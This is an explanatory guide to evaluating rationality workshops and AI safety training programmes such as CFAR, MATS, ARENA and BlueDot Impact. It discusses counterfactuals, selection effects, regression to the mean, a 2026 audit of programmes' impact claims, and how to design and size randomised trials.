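# How to evaluate rationality workshops and AI safety training programmes

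## What these programmes do and what it means for one to work

Since about 2012, a handful of non-profits have run short training programmes to try to change how people think or what they work on. Some teach rationality, meaning habits of thought and action that help people form accurate beliefs and reach their goals. Others prepare people for careers in AI safety, the field that tries to prevent advanced AI systems from causing large-scale harm. Evaluating such a programme means finding out what difference it made to the people who took it, which is harder than finding out how they are doing now.

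### The kinds of programme

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) is the best-known provider of rationality training, and its main product has been a four-day workshop. One habit it teaches is to spend five minutes, timed by a clock, trying to solve an important problem as soon as one notices it. CFAR hopes to change participants in many ways. In *2015 Longitudinal Study*, Keys grouped the changes he could measure by survey under well-being, personality, behaviour and productivity. He mostly left aside how well participants form beliefs and what they go on to do for the world, which CFAR also cares about.

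Online courses reach more people for less money. BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact* covers an intake with 450 applicants and 342 offers, at a cost of roughly £440 per student. The organisation estimates that only 18 of the 342 were already working on AI safety at admission.

A bootcamp is shorter and more intense. ARENA teaches the engineering skills needed for AI safety research. In September 2025 it brought 27 of about 280 applicants to London for five weeks. They studied neural networks, interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a trained model), reinforcement learning and how to test language models, and finished with a project of their own. ML4Good runs a gentler eight-day residential bootcamp, with all costs paid, for people from varied backgrounds who want to start a career in AI safety.

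Research fellowships are among the more selective programmes. MATS, the largest one covered here, pairs junior researchers with established ones who supervise a project. According to *Where do MATS alumni go?*, an analysis of the fellowship's alumni survey, each cohort now has about 120 fellows and about 100 mentors.

### Who wants to know, and why

Funders have the clearest reason to ask whether these programmes work. Laura Thomas-Walters (2026) estimates in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* that at least $70 million has been spent on AI safety talent programmes so far. She adds that Kairos, one of the organisations she examined, had just raised $50 million on the basis of a retrospective covering around 80 people. Very few funders make these decisions. *Improving Impact Infrastructure in the Talent Space* cites a 2024 finding that Open Philanthropy and EA Funds supplied 80% of the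 funding for talent work in effective altruism, the movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good.

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) judged one group of grants, to career-advising and fellowship programmes in five European countries and Israel, by the number of high-impact career changes each could bring about per unit of budget. That ratio is only informative if the programme caused the career changes. A grantmaker there argues in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* that past work of this kind has had large effects. She cites a multiplier argument (helping several people into the field can achieve more than working in it oneself), her team's surveys, and many conversations with people who now work on AI risk. The conversations were with people who did end up in the field, and they can only guess where they would be without the help.

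Applicants also want to know what a course adds, because a five-week bootcamp takes time away from a job or a degree, and some of them could have learned the material alone or found a post directly. ARENA participants estimated that learning the full content unsupervised would have taken them about 10.8 weeks on average, compared with four weeks of teaching. They were estimating what would have happened without the course, which nobody could observe, and every evaluation faces the same difficulty.

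### The programme effect

A programme's effect on a person is Y(1) − Y(0), where Y(1) is her outcome if she takes the programme and Y(0) is her outcome if she does not. The outcome might be whether she works full-time on AI safety eighteen months after the admission decision, counted as 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". Statisticians call Y(1) and Y(0) her potential outcomes. She either takes the programme or does not, so only one of them occurs. For a participant, the missing one is Y(0), which is called her counterfactual.

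Under this definition, it doesn't matter how a programme produces its effects. A participant at a CFAR workshop might learn a technique in class, make a friend there, volunteer for the organisation later, or start to see herself as the sort of person who attends such events, and Keys counts all of these as effects of the workshop. A programme can therefore work well even if its curriculum does very little.

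Jamie Bernardi, who ran BlueDot's AI safety courses, concluded in 2024 that "you'll never know the counterfactual", because people sign up when they are already interested. For any single student he is right. For a group the position is better, because an evaluator needs only the *average* of Y(0) among participants, and a well-chosen set of other people can supply an estimate of it. The danger lies in choosing them badly. Write E for an average, P for the participants and N for people who did not take part. The raw gap between the two groups then splits into two pieces:

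E(Y(1) | P) − E(Y(0) | N) = {E(Y(1) | P) − E(Y(0) | P)} + {E(Y(0) | P) − E(Y(0) | N)}

The algebra only subtracts and adds back the same quantity, the participants' average outcome without the programme. The first braced term is the programme's average effect on those who took part. The second is the selection effect, the difference that would have existed anyway because the programme admitted people who were going to do well. We can observe only the gap on the left-hand side, which can be large whether the programme had a large effect, had no effect or did harm.

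Suppose 100 people complete a fellowship and 80 of them enter the field, but 60 would have entered it anyway. The placement rate is 80%, and the programme's effect is 20 percentage points. If 30 out of 100 people who never took part also entered the field, the raw gap between the two groups is 50 points, but 30 of those points are due to selection, because the participants were already more likely to enter. If the fellowship cost £2,000 per participant, it cost £2,500 per placement but £10,000 per additional person in the field. If 75 participants would have entered anyway, the cost per additional person would be £40,000, while the placement rate, which the fellowship would advertise, would still be 80%.

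Even the 20 points are a net figure. The programme may have drawn in 20 people and put off nobody, or drawn in 30 and convinced 10 others that the work was not for them. A funder might value both effects. The effect also depends on the follow-up period. Of the 40 people who would not have entered within eighteen months, some would have entered within five years, and for them the programme brought the move forward rather than causing it.

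In January 2024 Chris Clay, who had collected more than 600 alumni profiles from nine fellowships, publicly asked for someone to measure the selection effect by finding out what proportion of alumni would have entered AI safety without a fellowship. As far as Thomas-Walters could tell, nobody has done this. As indirect evidence, she cites the MATS alumni survey, in which 30% said they would have taken part without a stipend. She argues that people this keen are the most likely to have entered the field anyway. The inference is reasonable but weak, because people might also be willing to come unpaid if they expected to gain a great deal from the fellowship that they could not get elsewhere.

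### What a placement rate leaves open

Whether a programme helps its participants, whether it should take more of them, and whether it makes the field larger are questions that can have different answers. A reader who sees an 80% placement rate may assume that the answer to all three is yes.

The worked example shows whether the programme helps its average participant. A funder deciding whether to pay for 70 places instead of 60 needs to know whether it helps the marginal participant, the last person admitted, and the answer may differ a good deal. A commenter who has rated hundreds of applicants to programmes such as ML4Good told Thomas-Walters that a bootcamp of 15 is really run for its three best participants, who often achieve more than the other twelve together. Another commenter similarly worried that one person in a cohort of 60 might contribute about half of its impact. Thomas-Walters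 replied to the second commenter that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to reach the field unaided, so the effect may well be largest at the margin. Arithmetic supports her reply for entry into the field, since if 95% of the top group would have entered anyway, a programme can add at most five percentage points. Her reply is less convincing for the quality of the work, since a gifted researcher may gain more from a good mentor than an average researcher does. The study she proposes, a regression discontinuity around the admission cutoff, would measure the effect at the margin but provide little information about the top three.

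An alumnus who takes a job adds to the field as a whole only if he would not otherwise have entered it and the employer would not otherwise have found somebody as good. If employers would have filled 15 of the 20 additional entrants' posts with equally capable candidates, the field has gained five people's work. Even a careful comparison of participants with other applicants cannot show whom employers would otherwise have hired, because that evidence lies with the employers. None of the programmes that Thomas-Walters examined had published anything on this question. The nearest thing she found was a remark by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that 15 of its headhunting placements went to candidates whom the employer was not otherwise considering.

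How much displacement matters depends on what the field is short of. Weronika Żurek, whose review of the subject Thomas-Walters relies on, finds shortages of senior mentors, experienced operations staff, grantmakers and people who build the field, and expects between 2,000 and 2,500 fellows to finish research programmes in 2026. On that account, junior researchers are the least scarce people in the pipeline. By contrast, *Why I'm excited about AI safety talent development initiatives* reports that key institutions "ruthlessly compete" for a small pool of people, and its author regularly gets requests for names. The two accounts conflict less than they appear to, because the second describes people who are already productive and know the field well, and a recent graduate of a fellowship may or may not be one of them. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders at the end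 of 2025 about talent needs and skills gaps. Such interviews can show which skills employers want, but measuring displacement would require asking about particular hires. Thomas-Walters suggests asking employers, at the point of hire, what they would have done if the candidate had not applied.

A programme can also be useful without placing anyone who would otherwise have missed out on a job. It can screen candidates for employers who have little time to do so, or help people find jobs months sooner. Ryan Kidd of MATS made the second point in reply to the audit, saying that the fellowship mainly aims to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible and does not claim that every hire depended on it. Speed is a fair aim, but measuring it still requires a counterfactual. If Y is the number of months until the first job, the effect is the number of months saved, which evaluators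 have to estimate by comparison with people who did not attend.

### The 2026 audit

Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist who is new to AI safety and has no stake in any of the programmes, examined how 17 of them measure their own impact. They included MATS, ARENA, BlueDot Impact, AI Safety Camp, the Anthropic Fellows programme and the Horizon Fellowship. She used AI to find and extract what each had published, then checked every figure against the live page.

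| Practice | Programmes out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Published a comparison group, control group or follow-up of rejected applicants | 0 |
| Specified outcome measures before a cohort ran | 0 |
| Published a response rate for the survey behind its claims | 2 |
| Published a full cost per outcome | 1 |
| Published caveats beside the headline figure | 2 |

The zero in the first row matters most, because without a comparison group the average of Y(0) has to be estimated some other way. Every programme that mentioned a counterfactual had estimated it by asking participants. MATS, which she considered one of the most transparent of the 17, did the same. In an alumni survey it published, 78% of respondents said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the fellowship, a figure that combines two quite different degrees of belief.

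She also found the boldest numbers in the least careful documents. LASR Labs gave its figure of 90% of alumni working in AI safety or security only in recruitment posts, and the Talos Fellowship gave its 70% (58 of 83) only in an appeal for donations. BlueDot Impact, which has raised $35 million, stated that 25% of graduates land "impactful roles" within six months, without defining such a role or giving the number of graduates the figure was based on. AI Safety Camp, which runs on $60,000 to $300,000 a year, was the only one to commission an outside assessment and publish it in full. She concluded that rigour seems to fall as funding rises. Kidd offered another explanation, that AI Safety Camp sought an assessment because it was struggling to raise money and the richer programmes had no such need. He added that MATS has the most money and tries to share a lot of data. The pattern is only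 an impression, since it is drawn from 17 programmes with one outside assessment among them.

Thomas-Walters said that she was not criticising any individual programme. The programmes are small and fast, she wrote, and the people who run them mostly have no training in evaluation and no time to spare. The oldest programme dates only from 2018, and most last less than six months. If there is little time left before very capable AI, evaluation takes hours away from building. Her complaint was that cheap retrospective studies were possible and nobody had run one.

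The counts describe what programmes have published, which may be less than what they or their funders know. Kidd says, for example, that Coefficient Giving has investigated MATS in detail several times without releasing the results. Two of the audit's supporting details also need correcting, though neither changes the five counts. Thomas-Walters writes that all 17 programmes reject a large majority of applicants and so have a ready supply of people who scored just below the cutoff. But BlueDot Impact made offers to about three in four applicants in 2022, so the supply was small for at least that intake. She also puts the MATS cohort at 60 scholars. *Where do MATS alumni go?* gives twice that number, which makes a study of MATS alone somewhat more feasible than she supposed.

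The quickest response came from ML4Good, a programme outside the 17. It replied that the audit had nudged it into publishing an impact assessment the day before. It had previously used the assessment only in a funding application. ML4Good said the assessment includes a response rate, an attempt to extrapolate to people who did not answer, a full cost per outcome, and caveats beside the headline figure. ML4Good had set its outcome measures before it surveyed alumni, but not before the cohorts ran. It had no comparison group and said it would aim to have one for its next cohort.

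## Comparing participants before and after

The easiest way to estimate what participants would have been like without a programme is to measure what they were like before it. An evaluator surveys the same people shortly before the programme and again some months later, and attributes the difference to the programme. This one-group design only needs answers from participants. It also deals with part of the selection problem. If people who sign up for a rationality workshop have always been more conscientious than their friends, the extra conscientiousness appears in both surveys and cancels out when the evaluator subtracts one from the other.

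Changes that were coming anyway do not cancel. Write X for a participant's score before the programme, and keep Y(1) and Y(0) for her later score with the programme and without it. The average change among the participants, P, then splits into two pieces:

E(Y(1) | P) − E(X | P) = {E(Y(1) | P) − E(Y(0) | P)} + {E(Y(0) | P) − E(X | P)}

The first braced term is the programme effect, and the second is how much the same people would have changed if they had not attended. The measured change equals the programme effect only if the second term is zero, meaning that without the programme, participants' average score would have been the same on both surveys. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the programme, so an evaluator using this design has to argue that the second term is zero.

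### CFAR's 2015 study

CFAR made the argument at length in its 2015 longitudinal study. Keys asked everyone who attended a four-day workshop between February 2014 and April 2015 to complete a survey about a week beforehand, and 196 did. He surveyed them again an average of 361 days later (range 190 to 564), and 135 (69%) answered. Participants were 26.8 years old on average.

He reported each change as an effect size, d, which is the average change divided by the standard deviation (SD) of the scores before the workshop. The SD measures how widely people's scores are spread. A d of 0.3 would move someone from the middle of the group to the 62nd percentile. The table gives about half of his results.

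| Measure | Change after about a year (d) |
|---|---|
| Effective approaches to projects | 0.45 |
| Emotions help rather than hinder | 0.41 |
| Satisfaction with work, school or career | 0.36 |
| Rate of acquiring useful techniques | 0.34 |
| Feeling less stuck in life | 0.31 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.24 |
| Happiness | 0.19 |
| Life satisfaction | 0.17 |
| Growth mindset (seeing oneself as able to change) | 0.07, not significant |
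| Income | 0.05, not significant |
| Openness to experience | 0.01, not significant |
| Hours worked | −0.10, not significant |

The first eight changes are statistically significant, meaning that if the true average change were zero, chance alone would produce a change as large as each of them less than one time in twenty. Before the workshop, participants said they found a technique that helped them about once every 98 days, and a year later about once every 59 days. For the projects measure, participants reported how regularly they planned and finished tasks, anticipated obstacles, and looked up what others had tried. Anticipating obstacles rose most, and the workshop taught it most directly, although Keys warned that participants may also have learned there which answer sounds best.

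The null results are weak evidence that the workshop had no effect. Keys asked for income over the previous 365 days, so anyone who answered the second survey after 190 days included income from before the workshop. The 95% confidence interval for growth mindset is roughly −0.10 to 0.24, which contains both zero and an effect as large as the one on conscientiousness.

The first survey can show whether participants already differed from other people before the workshop, as it did for growth mindset. In a 2013 census of readers of LessWrong, the online forum of the rationality community, CFAR alumni scored 0.21 SD higher on growth mindset than other readers. The workshops may not have caused this difference, because people in the 2015 study averaged 3.04 on a four-point scale before attending one, already above the alumni's average of 2.86 in the census. Keys took this as some evidence that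 people with a growth mindset are more likely to attend.

The study had no control group. CFAR had run a small randomised trial in 2012, but Keys judged that a new one would be expensive, because it would mean finding people who wanted to attend a workshop and then keeping them away for a year. Doing without a control group let him study many more participants, but he acknowledged that it weakened any causal claim. He devoted much of his write-up to other possible explanations of the results. One was that the 61 people who never answered had done worse than the rest, but he estimated that this had inflated the effects only modestly.

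### Growth over time

Over a year, people in their mid-twenties finish degrees, change jobs and find partners, with or without a workshop. In Keys's results, for example, satisfaction with romantic life rose by 0.15 SD, almost entirely because more people were in a relationship (67%, up from 58%). Satisfaction hardly changed among single people or among those with a partner. A workshop might well help someone find a partner, but many people of that age find one in any given year.

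Keys looked for signs of such growth in three places, beginning with published research on how people change with age. On average, happiness, life satisfaction, emotional stability and extraversion do not rise during people's twenties. Conscientiousness does, but only by about 0.03 SD a year, an eighth of the increase he measured. Ordinary ageing is therefore very unlikely to explain those five results. However, people who pay to spend four days improving themselves may already be improving faster than others their age. Keys also cited no age trends for the five largest effects in the table, four of which came from questions CFAR had written itself.

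Keys could test whether participants were already improving steadily by comparing older and younger participants before the workshop. If they were, the older ones should arrive with better scores. But the correlation between age and an overall score on twelve measures was 0.07, which is indistinguishable from zero. Even a correlation of about 0.24, the top of the margin of error, would mean an improvement of only 0.04 SD per year of age, given the spread of ages in this sample. This is strong evidence against slow growth over many years. However, as Keys partly acknowledged, the comparison may be skewed by who chooses to attend. If people come when they are dissatisfied with how they are doing, a 35-year-old participant may score no higher than a 25-year-old one, even if both have been improving for years.

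Keys also used the varying gap between the surveys to test whether participants were improving for reasons unrelated to the workshop. *Evaluating the effectiveness of a digital education programme for Swedish municipal politicians*, a 2026 evaluation with the same one-group design, notes that natural improvement becomes a bigger threat to the results as the interval grows, and that the politicians could have learned about elder care from staff or relatives in the meantime. By the same logic, if CFAR participants were improving for unrelated reasons, those surveyed after fifteen months should have improved more than those surveyed after six. Keys found a correlation of −0.05 between the length of the gap and the overall improvement, so if anything the people with longer gaps had improved slightly less.

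On its own, this test rules out steady growth as the whole explanation for the improvement, but allows it to account for as much as three quarters. The average improvement was 0.54 standard deviations of the individual improvements. If steady growth had produced all of it, the correlation between improvement and the gap would have been about 0.16, given how much the gaps varied. The observed correlation was −0.05, with a margin of error that reaches up to about 0.12. The published age trends and the comparison of ages make a share as large as three quarters implausible.

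None of the three checks would detect a burst of improvement. Somebody who decides in March to improve her life may book a workshop, start looking for a new job and see a therapist within a few weeks. By September, when the earliest follow-ups would reach her, most of the improvement could already have happened. She would then look the same at six months as at fifteen, and neither her age nor the average path of people in their twenties would reveal the burst.

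Taking the first survey could also have changed people. *The Dual Impact of Pretest Sensitisation* describes an experiment on a programme to improve students' scientific reasoning, in which only some groups took a test beforehand. Students on the programme outscored untaught students by 1.38 SD where both had taken the earlier test, but scored 0.20 SD lower where neither had. The groups had between 9 and 37 members. Among the untaught students, those who had taken the earlier test did worse than those who had not, which suggests that the groups differed in other ways too. This worry is minor for CFAR, because half an hour of questions is unlikely to matter a year later compared with a four-day workshop.

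### Regression to the mean

People may also improve because they were first measured at a low point. Someone who feels stuck in January is more likely than usual to sign up for a workshop, and is also likely to feel less stuck by the following January whatever she does. This is called regression to the mean. Unreliable questionnaires can cause it, but it can also happen with reliable ones. According to *Ignoring regression to the mean leads to unsupported conclusion about obesity*, it requires only that the first and second measurements are not perfectly correlated.

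Let r be the correlation between the two scores, and suppose that the average and the spread would stay the same if nothing were done. The best prediction of a person's second score is then the population mean plus r times her first distance from it. Subtracting her first score gives the change to expect:

expected change without any effect = (1 − r) × (population mean − first score)

*Statistical methods for analyzing change over time of continuous outcomes*, a 2026 review of health research, includes several corrections that shrink the first score towards the population mean. For a workshop, that mean is the average score of people like the participants, which may be well above or below the general public's.

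Suppose participants arrive half a standard deviation below their usual level and r is 0.7. The formula gives an expected rise of 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 SD. CFAR measured an increase of 0.17 in life satisfaction, so a workshop that had no effect on it could have produced nearly the same result. If participants had instead arrived half a standard deviation above their usual level, the expected change would have been a fall of 0.15, and the workshop's true effect would be about 0.32.

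Keys did not report r, but it can be estimated from his figures. For each measure he gave the effect size (d), the number of people (n) and the test statistic (t), which is the average change divided by its standard error. If scores were equally spread in both surveys, then r = 1 − d²n/(2t²). For life satisfaction, r is 0.56, so participants who arrived half a standard deviation below their usual level would rise by 0.22 standard deviations through regression alone, which is more than CFAR measured. Dividing each effect by (1 − r) gives how far below their usual level participants would have had to start for regression alone to produce it.

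| Measure | Change (d) | Implied r | How low participants must have arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction | 0.17 | 0.56 | 0.4 SD |
| Feeling less stuck in life | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.5 SD |
| Emotions help rather than hinder | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.6 SD |
| Satisfaction with work, school or career | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.7 SD |
| Conscientiousness | 0.24 | 0.81 | 1.2 SD |
| Effective approaches to projects | 0.45 | 0.66 | 1.3 SD |

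Regression to the mean could easily explain the first two results, since a modest setback can put people half a standard deviation below their usual satisfaction, and feeling stuck might lead them to apply. The changes in conscientiousness and the approach to projects are much harder to explain this way. It is difficult to believe that the *average* participant arrived more than a full standard deviation less conscientious than usual. Regression may have contributed to those results, but it is very unlikely to explain them fully.

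These figures are approximate. If the workshop helped some people more than others, this lowered r, and participants would have to have arrived even lower. But formulas of this kind can understate regression. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* applies one to 34 people with poor physical health scores in the control group of a health-coaching study. The formula predicted a rise of 3.38 points, but their scores rose by 8.28. This was partly because the 34 had started further below average than the formula assumed.

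Regression to the mean also makes it risky to look for the people who gained most. Clifton and Clifton (2019), in *The correlation between baseline score and post-intervention score*, show that the change between two scores is always correlated with the first score, usually negatively. People who start low therefore tend to rise more than people who start high, even if the programme had no effect. An evaluator who reports that a workshop worked best for the people who started out worst may have found only regression to the mean.

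Regression to the mean would exaggerate the workshop's effects if CFAR's participants tended to arrive at a low point. Keys thought they might arrive at a low or a high point, since people might sign up when they feel stuck or when they feel ambitious. He pointed out that many sign up months ahead, which gives them time to drift back towards normal before the first survey. He also asked CFAR staff, without telling them why, to rate whether participants tend to arrive at a low point (−10) or a high point (10). Five people replied, with ratings of +3, −4, +3, −2 and +2. He concluded from the average of 0.4 that regression had probably left the effects about right or made them look slightly too small, though he stressed that this was uncertain.

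The poll is very weak evidence. Two of the five thought participants arrive low and three thought they arrive high, and all five stressed that they were guessing. They mostly met participants at the workshop, so they had little idea how participants had been six months earlier. The scale also doesn't convert into standard deviations, so a rating of −4 might mean a shortfall too small to matter or one large enough to explain the whole rise in life satisfaction.

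CFAR could have checked for this more easily. It could have put a few of the survey questions on the application form. A rise in scores between application and arrival would have shown directly that people had applied at a low point. CFAR could also have compared people who booked months ahead with people who booked in the last few weeks. If regression to the mean explained the results, the late bookers should have improved more.

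### The comparison group CFAR did not use

CFAR posted *Results of a One-Year Longitudinal Study of CFAR Alumni* on LessWrong in December 2015. A commenter objected that a follow-up study can have a comparison group without randomising anyone. For example, CFAR could have surveyed people who had wanted to attend but couldn't make the dates. If those people had improved as much over the year as the participants did, there would have been no reason to credit the workshop with the participants' improvement.

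CFAR replied that it had considered the idea, but that too few people fitted that description. To get a large enough group, it would have had to recruit much more broadly, from LessWrong readers in general, newsletter subscribers or rejected applicants. It had decided against this, though it might do so in future, and it asked the commenter whether such a group would have made the results much more convincing. He thought that people interested in CFAR would probably be a good enough comparison group, depending on how closely they resembled the participants at the start.

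The worry about small numbers was justified for life satisfaction but not for the approach to projects. If the nine workshops had produced thirty people who couldn't attend because of clashing dates, the difference between their average change in life satisfaction and the participants' would have had a standard error of about 0.19, larger than the effect in question. For the approach to projects, the standard error would have been about 0.17 against an effect of 0.45, which is precise enough to be useful. This group would also have been a better comparison than the larger group of newsletter subscribers. People who were about to attend and couldn't were at much the same point in their lives as those who did, so they would have shared any burst of growth and any regression to the mean, unlike subscribers surveyed on an arbitrary date. Surveying subscribers would show how much interested people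 change in an ordinary year, which Keys's three checks already covered fairly well.

The commenter also warned against a common mistake, which is to conclude that participants improved significantly more than the comparison group because only the participants' improvement was significant. An evaluator has to test the difference between the two groups' changes. For example, participants' life satisfaction rose by 0.17 with a standard error of 0.08, which is just significant. A rise of 0.08 in a comparison group of the same size would not be significant, yet the difference of 0.09 between the groups could easily be chance.

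### The 2015 figures in 2026

CFAR stopped running regular workshops after 2020 and relaunched them with a pilot in November 2025. *My experience of the 2025 CFAR Workshop*, written by a participant in February 2026, cited the 2015 study as evidence that the workshops work. He compared the study's effect on work satisfaction, 0.36, with the effect of antidepressants, typically about 0.3. But the antidepressant figure is the difference between patients who took the drug and patients who took a placebo, and patients on a placebo often improve considerably too. CFAR's figure is the whole change from before to after, including any change that would have happened without the workshop. When a commenter pointed out that the study had no control group, the participant agreed that the comparison was flawed.

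The workshops have also changed since 2015. CFAR describes the new ones as about two-thirds classic content and one-third new, taught by instructors who now all work very part-time. The old results may still largely apply, but there is no comparable evidence for the new third. When CFAR announced the relaunch in September 2025, it said it had tried out the new material much less than the old, and it listed what data to collect among its unsolved puzzles.

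CFAR's announcements up to June 2026 include no before-and-after measurements from the relaunched workshops. CFAR surveyed participants at the end of the November workshop and reported that a problem-solving exercise in pairs was the most popular activity. It also asked participants who they had been at the workshop and how that differed from their usual selves. These answers can help instructors improve their classes, but they can't show whether any changes lasted, because participants gave them while still at the workshop.

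CFAR itself says that randomised trials have not verified most of what it teaches. A one-year follow-up of the November participants would not be due until November 2026, and a single workshop of about 25 people would be too small to settle much, since the standard error for a change in life satisfaction would again be about 0.19. CFAR would have to pool several workshops, as it did in 2015, and survey people before each one. It scheduled its third workshop for 30 September to 4 October 2026.

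## Random assignment and what the control group does instead

The most reliable way to get a comparison group that resembles the participants is to let chance decide who takes part. A programme draws lots among applicants it would be happy to admit, offers places to the winners and follows up everyone. The losers are the control group. Since the draw takes no account of who the applicants are, winners and losers would on average have done equally well without the programme:

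E(Y(0) | winners) = E(Y(0) | losers)

Random assignment makes the selection effect zero on average, including any part due to unmeasured ambition or connections. It also solves the main problems of a before-and-after study. People in the control group applied at the same time as those admitted and in much the same mood, so they go through the same personal growth and regression to the mean. These changes can be large. Patients on waiting lists improved by 0.505 SD in a 2012 review of ten depression trials, abstracted in *Sample records for randomized waitlist-controlled trial*.

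Random assignment can still produce groups that differ by chance. Suppose 60% of applicants would enter AI safety without a fellowship, and a lottery gives places to 120 applicants and rejects another 120. The difference between the groups in the share who would have entered anyway has a standard error of about 6 percentage points. About one lottery in twenty will therefore produce a gap of more than 12 points even if the fellowship has no effect. Larger groups reduce this kind of error, but not selection effects.

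### Ways of randomising

The simplest form of random assignment is a lottery among applicants who meet a minimum standard. Avery (2013), in *Evaluation of the College Possible Program*, studied a two-year college preparation programme for high-school students in Minneapolis and St. Paul. The programme admitted 134 of 238 students at random, and he estimated that it raised initial enrolment at four-year colleges by more than 15 percentage points. Cohodes, Ho and Robles (2022), in *STEM Summer Programs for Underrepresented Youth Increase STEM Degrees*, used random offers to study summer programmes in science and engineering, which are closer to a bootcamp.

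Animal Advocacy Careers' *Evidence from two studies of EA careers advice interventions* describes two lotteries for services closer to AI safety training. The organisation helps people find work that benefits animals. It invited 161 of 321 applicants to a nine-week online course and 68 of 134 to a one-hour advice call. It emailed everyone else to apologise that it could not provide the service.

Lotteries can seem unfair, since the best applicant may lose a place at a critical point in her career. In the discussion of Thomas-Walters's audit, one commenter argued that the ranking of the strongest applicants is mostly noise, so a lottery is acceptable if the programme announces it beforehand. He also suggested giving applicants who lose the lottery a certificate saying they were good enough to get in. This would change what the trial measures. If employers value a fellowship partly as a sign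 of selection, the certificate would give the control group some of that benefit, and the trial would mainly measure what the fellowship adds beyond it.

With a waiting list, applicants assigned to the control group get a place later. Fewer people object to this, but the control group disappears once its members attend, so a programme that wanted to measure careers at eighteen months would have to keep them waiting that long. People who have been promised a place might also stop looking for alternatives, which would make the programme look better than it is.

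A programme that runs several times a year can randomise start dates instead of admission. It admits people for the whole year, randomly assigns them to the spring or autumn cohort, and compares the two groups just before the autumn cohort begins. This design suits outcomes that should appear quickly, such as finding a first job, but it cannot show whether any difference would have lasted.

In a randomised encouragement design, the evaluator prompts randomly chosen people to apply and leaves the admissions process unchanged. Open Philanthropy describes a trial that gave high-achieving students from low-income families application fee waivers and information about selective colleges, which made them more likely to apply to such colleges and to enrol. In a trial of college information, Hoxby and Turner (2013) found that students who received the information earned first-year grades as good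 as the control students', despite having better-prepared classmates.

To estimate the effect of the programme, the evaluator divides the prompt's effect on career entry by its effect on enrolment. Suppose an invitation raises the share of people who take an online course from 5% to 15%, and the share who enter the field from 20% to 22%. The 10% who took the course because of the invitation account for the extra 2 percentage points, so the course raised their chance of entering the field by 20 percentage points. This assumes that the invitation changes careers only by getting people onto the course. The method also needs a large mailing list, because detecting a rise from 20% to 22% requires about 6,500 people in each group.

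### How many people a trial needs

Researchers usually want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the effect is real. With n people in each group, the difference between two averages has a standard error of √(2/n) standard deviations. A result is significant at the 5% level if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. For the estimate to clear that line four times out of five, the true effect must be 0.84 standard errors beyond it, or 2.80 in all. Setting d equal to 2.80 × √(2/n) and solving for n gives:

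n per group ≈ 15.7 / d²

A trial therefore needs about 175 people per group to detect an effect of 0.3, and 63 to detect one of 0.5. Halving the effect quadruples the number. For a yes-or-no outcome with shares p and q in the two groups, the rule becomes:

n per group ≈ 7.85 × {p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)} / (p − q)²

Detecting a rise in the placement rate from 50% to 65% takes about 167 people per group. With 120 places and 120 lottery losers, the smallest rise a fellowship could detect is about 17 or 18 percentage points, or an effect of 0.36 standard deviations on a continuous measure.

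The table applies the same reasoning to several real and hypothetical trials. It assumes that everyone answers the follow-up and that the evaluator doesn't use earlier measurements.

| Trial | Winners | Losers | Smallest effect detectable with 80% power (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFAR, 2012 | 15 | 17 | 1.0 |
| One ARENA-sized cohort (hypothetical) | 27 | 27 | 0.76 |
| Animal Advocacy Careers, advice calls | 68 | 66 | 0.48 |
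| Animal Advocacy Careers, online course | 161 | 160 | 0.31 |
| Fellowship (hypothetical) | 120 | 120 | 0.36 |
| The same fellowship with more losers | 120 | 360 | 0.30 |
| Two such cohorts pooled | 240 | 240 | 0.26 |

A heavily oversubscribed programme can gain some precision by following more applicants who lost the admission lottery than applicants who won, provided that all of them met the admission standard. Pooling cohorts helps more. The evaluator draws lots within each cohort, compares winners with losers from the same cohort, and averages the results. *Bridges to Success* reports a two-cohort randomised trial of intensive support for people in poverty. The estimated effect on employment after three years was 9 percentage points, plus or minus 9. That estimate is nearly useless for decisions on its own, but combined with other studies it suggested a moderately positive effect.

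A measurement taken before random assignment can reduce the required sample just as much. If its correlation with the final outcome is r, adjusting for it multiplies the required sample by 1 − r². Keys's figures for conscientiousness imply an r of about 0.81, which would cut the 175 people per group to about 60. With the same adjustment, CFAR would need about 94 people per group to detect the 0.24 SD rise he measured, or roughly four workshops of 25 people and an equally large waiting list. Adjustment helps less with placement, which can't be measured before the programme. An application score that correlated at 0.3 with later employment would reduce the sample by only 9%.

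Null results from small trials are also easy to misread. A commenter from the Centre for Effective Altruism worried that a disappointing result from a study of 100 people would convince readers that a programme does not work. With 50 people per group, such a study could reliably detect only effects above 0.56 standard deviations, so it could easily miss a smaller effect that still mattered. Another commenter pointed out that failing to find an effect is not the same as showing that there is none. To show that a programme has no effect large enough to matter, the evaluator has to run an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out effects of that size.

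The results from Animal Advocacy Careers are hard to interpret, partly for this reason. The invited applicants did better on several measures, such as changes to their career plans, and the organisation took this as tentative evidence that both services work. Rethink Priorities, a research group, reanalysed the data with other methods and found effects of similar size, but none was statistically significant. More of the control group than of the invited applicants failed to finish the surveys. The trial of calls could also only detect effects of 0.48 SD or more, which would be remarkably large for an hour's conversation.

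### When the losers go elsewhere

In the eighteen months after losing a lottery for a fellowship place, an applicant can apply to another fellowship, hire a tutor or work through ARENA's material alone. Statisticians call it contamination when members of the control group receive something like the treatment.

Suppose 60% of applicants would enter the field with no fellowship at all, and 80% would enter after one, so the true effect is 20 points. If 40% of the losers join a similar and equally good fellowship, 68% of the losers will enter the field. The observed gap is then 12 points:

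gap = effect × (share of winners who attend − share of losers who attend) = 20 × (1 − 0.4) = 12

The smaller gap is also harder to detect. Without contamination the trial would need about 79 people per group, and with it about 206.

The 12 points measure the effect of winning a place in this fellowship when applicants can still apply to others, which is what an applicant choosing where to apply should care about. A funder who pays for most of the fellowships and is deciding whether to pay for any needs the effect compared with no fellowship, which is 20 points. An evaluator can calculate that figure by dividing 12 by 0.6, provided that the other fellowships work equally well and that the losers who joined them gained as much as anyone else would have. To do this, she has to ask the losers what they did.

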